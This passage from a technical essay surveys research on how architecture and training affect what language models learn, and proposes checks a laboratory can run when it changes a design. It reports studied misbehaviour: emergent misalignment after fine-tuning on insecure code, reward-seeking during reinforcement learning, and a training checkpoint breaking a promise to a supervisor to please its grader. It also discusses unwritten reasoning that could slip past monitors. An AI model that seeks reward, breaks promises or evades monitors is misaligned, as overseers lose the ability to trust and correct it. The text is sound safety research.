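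Penalizing slow reporters could favour the first rule, since working out what a person would conclude may take longer than reading off a fact the predictor has already represented. But translating that fact into an answer could also be slow, and Christiano and colleagues describe a possible counterexample to this proposal and to each of the others they consider. Their argument concerns the worst case, and they ran no experiments.

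Several design choices affect which rule is easier. Looped layers and written reasoning let a model run a long simulation without extra weights, which weakens any speed advantage the first rule has. A very small reporter, such as a single linear layer, cannot simulate a person by itself, but it could still read off a belief that the predictor has computed. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people would say, which makes simulating a person easier, but it also gives the model concepts close to human ones, which should shorten the translation. The worry is therefore greater for a system that learns mainly from raw sensor data.

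In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear classifiers trained on internal vectors from the models' middle layers could often recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between prompts with truthful and untruthful answers, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones.

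For these models and questions, the translation was short enough for a linear classifier to find. But people knew all the answers, so the experiment does not test the case that worries Christiano and colleagues, in which the model has information its labellers lack. The models were also all transformers trained on text, so we don't know how much the result depends on the architecture or the type of training data.

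### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than its examples require. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. This did not happen when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the broad effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code.

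At least two rules fit such data. The model could learn to behave badly only in the narrow setting of the examples, or to behave badly in general. The general rule is shorter to state because it has no condition, but a pretrained model can easily tell code from other topics, so the condition might add very little complexity.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow rule if training includes a penalty for changing its answers in other domains. They then compared the changes that produced narrow and general misalignment. The general change fitted the training data better, stood up better to random disturbance, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text.

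A solution that survives small changes to its weights occupies a larger region of weight space. Hahn and Rofin use the same idea to explain why transformers favour functions of low sensitivity. Here, though, much of the bias must come from pretraining. A randomly initialized network has no representation of a harmful assistant to strengthen, so it would not easily learn the rule "behave badly in general".

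The conclusion has held across several model families, though the strength of the effect varies. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B than in GPT-4o. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. This produced misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion parameters. In some cases, around 40% of answers were misaligned.

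These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of architecture. The three open model families are all transformers with rotary encoding, gated feed-forward layers and similar normalization. They differ in pretraining data and earlier fine-tuning as well as in design. Changing the dataset from code to advice made a large difference within a single family, so differences between families could easily come from data too.

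### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model which answers to give. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever the model already does that earns reward, including habits the developers never asked for. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the outcome as the product of how much a pattern of thought contributes to behaviour that gets it reinforced and how likely the pattern was in the first place.

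Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to give researchers measurements for comparing and testing the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it in experiments with several models and training set-ups.

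*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to end up seeking reward for its own sake. A simplified calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model can earn the same extra reward with a habit that works in only one environment or with a general strategy that works in all environments. In basic policy-gradient training, the model has to try a behaviour before training can strengthen it, and the resulting change in the behaviour's probability is proportional to how common it already is. If a rare behaviour has probability p, that probability therefore grows at a rate proportional to p², and the time the behaviour takes to become common is proportional to 1/p.

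Suppose each habit starts with a probability of 1 in 100 and the general strategy with 1 in 10,000. Training across N environments strengthens each habit 1/N of the time and the general strategy all the time. In suitable units, a habit then takes 100 × N steps to become common, and the general strategy takes 10,000.

| Environments | Steps for the habits | Steps for the general strategy | Which becomes common first |
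|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | Habit |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Habits |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | General strategy |

Whichever strategy becomes common first gets most of the available reward, which leaves little pressure to learn the other. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to become common at the same time as the other. The boundary between the two outcomes is then a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, which is roughly what *Physics of RL* also finds.

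For this argument to work, the general strategy must be useful in many places and not too rare at the start, but it doesn't need a short description. Architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning can all affect the result by changing the starting probabilities. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on this starting point and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which training amplifies early advantages. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the early advantage that attention heads gain grows by the same p² rule.

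Varied training can therefore rule out some bad strategies and favour others. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels ruled out a bad rule that had fitted all the earlier data. But if a reward-seeking strategy earns full reward in every environment, adding environments does not rule it out, and gives it an advantage over habits that work in only some of them.

Good traits can also generalize broadly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness during reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved its models on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with 100 training steps of 512 responses each. The traits carried over to new domains and other alignment tests, and the model became harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a harmful character.

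The same method had much weaker effects on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for these models and that newer models had less room to improve. Reward-seeking also varies between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured an increase in it during the training of an OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no sign of such an increase in the open model Olmo 3. None of these comparisons held the data fixed while changing the architecture, so they cannot show whether architecture contributed to the differences.

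## Checks a laboratory can run when the architecture changes

A laboratory that builds its own models can change the architecture while keeping the training data fixed, but it can also learn something from much cheaper experiments. The table lists five checks, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What the laboratory has to train | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight profiles | Nothing | How complex each design's functions are before training |
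| Learning curves | A few small models | What each design learns first, and how sensitive the result is |
| Ambiguous training sets | Dozens of small models per design | Which of several rules each design extends to new inputs |
| Matched pairs | Several language models per design | Whether the same training leads to the same behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
| Full safety evaluations | Only the model it plans to use | How that model behaves |

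### Random-weight profiles

A laboratory can compare the simplicity bias of the old and new designs using only their code and their usual distributions of starting weights. It draws perhaps 1,000 sets of weights for each design, runs all the networks on the same inputs and scores the complexity of the functions they compute. It should use at least two measures of complexity, because a change such as looping may make functions simpler by one measure and more complex by another. It should also repeat the test with larger weights, since weights can grow during training.

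A laboratory can usefully test each change separately as well as all of them together. Teney and colleagues found that gating raises complexity and residual connections lower it, so a redesign that added both might leave the average complexity score unchanged but still alter which functions the network favours.

For each design, the check produces a range of complexity scores and a count of how often random networks compute particular rules. The count gives little information about rare rules, because a rule that never appears in n draws could still have a probability as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). With 1,000 draws that is 0.3%, so the check cannot distinguish a rule with a probability of one in 10,000 from one that the design never computes.

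The main limitation of testing networks with random weights is that it misses the effects of training. It would not show that deeper ReLU networks rely more on large, easily extracted features, or that the optimizer Muon changes which solution a network learns.

The laboratory can also count, without running any model, how many layers a design can apply in sequence before it has to write a token. Suppose the old design has 60 layers, and the new one also has 60 but runs the middle 40 three times. The count rises from 60 to 20 + 3 × 40 = 140. If the new design also passes its final internal vectors on to the next token without turning them into words, the count keeps growing and reaches 14,000 after 100 tokens. This is an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, and a model may use much less. But the limit is directly relevant to arguments that scheming takes too much computation or would show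 up in a model's written reasoning.

### Learning curves in small models

For this check, the laboratory trains small versions of both designs on a function made of known parts, such as a weighted sum of parities of one, two and four bits. At regular intervals, it multiplies the model's output by each parity and averages over many inputs to measure how much of that part the model has learned. It also measures the model's sensitivity by flipping random input bits. With 10,000 flips, it can measure a sensitivity of 3% to within about 0.3 percentage points.

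The result is a curve for each part of the function and one for sensitivity. If the old design learns the one-bit part long before the four-bit part, but the new design learns them together, an argument that relies on the network learning simple rules first needs new evidence.

A difference in learning speed can look like a difference in bias, as when extra training examples slowed learning in the transformers that Paren trained. The laboratory should therefore compare the designs both at the same training error and after the same number of steps.

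The laboratory also has to tune each design separately, because a poor learning rate can make a capable design look incapable, as happened with the 32-layer model in the looped-transformer experiments. *Trapped by simplicity* first searched for settings that suited each architecture on clean data, then drew the settings for each run from a slightly wider range.

These curves describe tasks whose parts the researchers chose. Nobody knows how to split "wants to be helpful" into parts like that, so the order in which a network design learns parities may be weak evidence of the order in which it learns goals.

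### Ambiguous training sets

An ambiguous training set is one that at least two rules fit equally well. The laboratory trains many copies of each design on such a set, using a different random seed for each copy, and tests them on inputs where the rules disagree. It then counts how many copies follow each rule and how many follow neither.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used this method in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* to find out which design choices affect the grammar rules a network learns. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The dogs do bark" into "Do the dogs bark?" The training examples fit both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary (a helper word such as "do" or "don't") to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", the main-verb rule gives "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?"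 and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?"

The networks read one word at a time, using one of three recurrent units: a simple recurrent network (SRN), a GRU or an LSTM. Some also had attention, which selected words either by position alone or by both position and content. The table shows how often a network's question began with the main verb's auxiliary. Each figure is the median across 100 random seeds.

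| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The type of attention had opposite effects in SRNs and GRUs, so testing it in one design would not have predicted its effect in the other. GRUs and LSTMs, which engineers often treat as interchangeable, also behaved very differently. This is partly because a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which makes counting positions easier. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score rose from 5% to 43%.

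Random seeds also mattered. SRNs with attention by content ranged from 17% to 90%, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. A laboratory that trained one copy of each design could easily mistake this variation for an effect of architecture.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, tested transformers and convolutional networks as well as LSTMs, again with 100 seeds each. In one task, the networks were trained on four examples, such as "aaaabaaaa" with the answer "b". Two rules fit these examples, since the answer could be the middle symbol or the fifth. The longer string "aaaaaabaaaaaa" distinguishes the rules because its middle symbol is "b" and its fifth is "a".

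| Design | Seeds that always chose the middle symbol | Seeds that always chose the fifth symbol | Cost of the middle rule | Cost of the fifth-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |

The last two columns give a more sensitive score, which is useful when most seeds follow neither rule perfectly. After training a network on the ambiguous examples, the researchers tested it on a few new examples labelled by one of the rules. They scored each label as −ln p, where p is the probability the network had given to that label, so a label given probability 1 scores 0 and a label given probability one half scores 0.69. They then added the new examples to the training set, trained the network again from its starting weights, and repeated the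 process with the next few. The network learns the rule with the lower total score more easily. Plain LSTMs' scores show a clear preference for the middle rule, although only 5% of these networks followed it perfectly.

A small change to the task can reverse a network's preference. In another experiment, each network was trained on a single example, in which the input was a row of a's and the output was a row of b's twice as long. When the example had 5 a's, 97% of LSTMs with attention gave 10 b's for every new input, but when it had 20 a's, 98% doubled the length of each new input. Transformers and convolutional networks always repeated the output from their training example. A laboratory should therefore vary the length of the examples before it attributes a preference to an architecture.

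McCoy and colleagues found that LSTMs prefer rules based on word order, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that they prefer rules based on nested structure. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout. They used a rate of 50%, compared with 10% in the earlier study, and found that low rates shift networks towards word-order rules. Across 136 combinations of settings, however, a network's preference reversed only three times. Their transformers and convolutional networks also encoded position differently, so the contrast between the two may not come entirely from attention.

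### How many seeds

Suppose 18 of 20 seeds of the old design pick rule A, but only 12 of 20 seeds of the new design do. The drop from 90% to 60% looks large. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. In total, 30 of the 40 runs chose rule A. If we divide the runs at random into two groups of 20, the probability that one particular group contains at least 18 of those 30 is

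[C(20,18)·C(20,12) + C(20,19)·C(20,11) + C(20,20)·C(20,10)] / C(40,30) ≈ 0.032

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A difference this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.065. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so 20 seeds each are too few.

Even if the true rates are 90% and 60%, an experiment with 20 seeds per design gives a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time. With 40 seeds per design, it does so about 80% of the time. If the true rates are 90% and 75%, reaching that 80% takes about 110 seeds per design.

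Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a laboratory runs 20 independent comparisons with a significance cut-off of 0.05, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the designs behave identically. It should choose its main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result with new random seeds.

### Matched pairs of language models

To see how a design behaves after pretraining, the laboratory has to pretrain both designs on the same text in the same order, then give them the same alignment training. In reinforcement learning, the two models learn from different data because they produce different answers, but the tasks and reward rules can still be the same.

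The models do not have to be large. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^19 operations at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Training five seeds of each of two designs at that size would take ten times as many operations, or about five millionths of a training run of 10^26 operations. Models this small might not show the behaviour of interest, so the laboratory would have to run a pilot first.

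Paren notes that no single way of matching two designs is clearly fair to both, because they can differ in parameters, computation, memory and running time. For example, a looped model does more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and has fewer parameters than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation. The laboratory could compare the designs twice, matching them once by parameters and once by computation. A difference that appears in both comparisons is less likely to come from size.

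The laboratory then compares the models on inputs unlike those in training. It could test them on much longer texts, or fine-tune both designs on the same harmful medical advice and measure how far the bad behaviour spreads. It compares the difference between designs with the variation between seeds of the same design. This check can link a difference in behaviour to the architecture, which evaluating a single finished model cannot do. But it may miss effects that appear only in larger models or after much longer reinforcement learning.

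### Measuring reward-seeking

A matched pair could also reveal whether one design is more inclined to seek reward. Ordinary tests cannot easily show this, because a model that wants to please its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves just like one that wants to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes:

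1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one option and users prefer the opposite. One version says that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones.
2. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each chooses the first option.

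If R₁ is the rate in the copy whose grader prefers the option and R₂ the rate in the other copy, the score is

ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive score means the model follows the grader more than the users. Using log odds keeps the score sensitive when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Both sets of documents must describe the users' preferences as well as the grader's. In early tests that described only one party's preferences, models trained to please someone else often assumed that this person had the same preferences, so the measurement failed. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the beliefs into the model instead of putting them in the prompt, because a model might recognize such a prompt as a test.

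They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its work. A copy of a late-stage model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if the preferences were swapped. For an early-stage model, the rates were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the score rose from about 0.7 for the early-stage model to about 4.2 for the late-stage one.

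On tests of coding style, the model's preference for the grader over other parties also grew during training. Its preferences between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The comparisons without the grader would be a useful control when testing a new architecture. If the new architecture simply learned the documents better, its scores should rise in all the comparisons, including those without the grader.

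Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this mostly to how they trained that model. A laboratory with a new architecture should repeat this check on it, because the method depends on how well a model remembers the documents and applies them.

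The full method needs 36 fine-tuned copies of each model to cover four parties, three coding habits and both directions. Five seeds of each of two designs would need 360 copies. Testing only the grader against users, with users against leadership as a control, would reduce this to 120.

Their results also show why a test of architecture has to compare models trained in the same way. Documents about the grader's preferences changed how often the open model gpt-oss-120b showed one coding habit by an average of 33 percentage points, but changed the rate for Kimi K2.5 by only 2. These models differ in both design and training, so either could explain the gap.

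### Safety evaluations on the full model

The last check is to repeat the laboratory's safety evaluations on the model it plans to use, even if the previous model passed them all. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers look for failures. A change of architecture can affect each one. For example, a classifier trained on one model's internal vectors will generally not work on another's, and a monitor that reads written reasoning may be less informative if the new model does more of its reasoning without writing it out.

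The laboratory should therefore test its monitors as well as the model. It can train known failures into test models of each design, for example by fine-tuning them to sabotage code, and measure how many the monitors catch. Outside testers can repeat some of these tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organizations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

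Full evaluations give the most direct evidence about the model people will use, but they usually cover a single training run, so they cannot separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of new data or the random seed. A model that seeks reward may also pass because it recognizes what the tests reward. A laboratory can apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the full model to help with this problem.

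### What should count as a warning

A laboratory should decide what counts as a warning before it sees the results. In the small-model checks, it could reasonably count a change in the preferred rule that appears in several tasks and persists with new seeds. For matched pairs, it could count a difference in behaviour between designs clearly larger than the variation between seeds. On the full model, a higher reward-seeking score or a monitor that misses more planted failures would be enough for a warning, whatever the cause.

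A warning from a quick check is a reason to run a more thorough one, but not a reason to abandon the design. The new preference may be an improvement, since the check would also give a warning if the old design followed a shortcut and the new one followed the intended rule.

Passing the small-model checks is weak evidence about a large model's goals. McCoy and colleagues gave their networks a second grammar task, changing sentences from the past to the present tense. Given "My dog by the cats swam", a network could make the verb agree with its subject ("swims") or with the nearest noun ("swim"). Every ordinary recurrent design that learned the task followed the nearest noun, including those that had preferred the main-verb rule for questions. Only a model built around each sentence's correct grammatical structure followed the structural rule in both tasks. If a preference does not carry over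 between two tasks in simple English grammar, it is unlikely to tell us much about whether a large model will have the goals its developers intend.

Passing small-model checks might change a laboratory's estimate of the risk very little. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a new design makes harmful goals more likely, and its checks give a warning for 30% of harmful changes and 20% of harmless ones. A pass then lowers the chance to 8.9%, and a warning raises it to 14.3%. The real rates are unknown, because nobody has tested whether results on small tasks predict misaligned behaviour in large models. Laboratories could gather that evidence by also running the small-model checks on the designs used in matched pairs.

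### What developers and rules require now

OpenAI's published policies tie safety measures mainly to what a model can do and how the company plans to use it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests at the internal-use stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

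These triggers are capability levels, stages of use and training runs, so a new architecture would set one off only if it made a model more capable or required a new run. The same is true of a trigger Google DeepMind used in 2025. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company's governance bodies would review its response plan when a model reached "alert thresholds".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering architecture in its section on loss of control. Its middle risk tier includes models that can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read their written reasoning. A design that allows more unwritten reasoning could make detection easier to avoid. But the tier depends on what a model demonstrably can do, while a laboratory could identify such a design change before training by counting the steps between tokens. OpenAI describes most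 of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer can skip some requirements, such as evaluation by outside experts, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. One condition is that the models have no known differences, including in architecture, that could foreseeably increase the risk. A new architecture does not automatically fail this condition. The developer has to judge whether the change could increase the risk, and results from matched pairs would inform that judgment.

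Developers could also add an explicit trigger for these checks to existing safety documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope, the conditions under which a safety argument holds, as one of the four parts of a safety case. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. In either place, a developer could list specific design changes, such as looping layers, replacing attention or passing internal vectors between tokens, and name the checks each would require. OpenAI could add such a list to the new version of its safety rules, which it was preparing in August 2026 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
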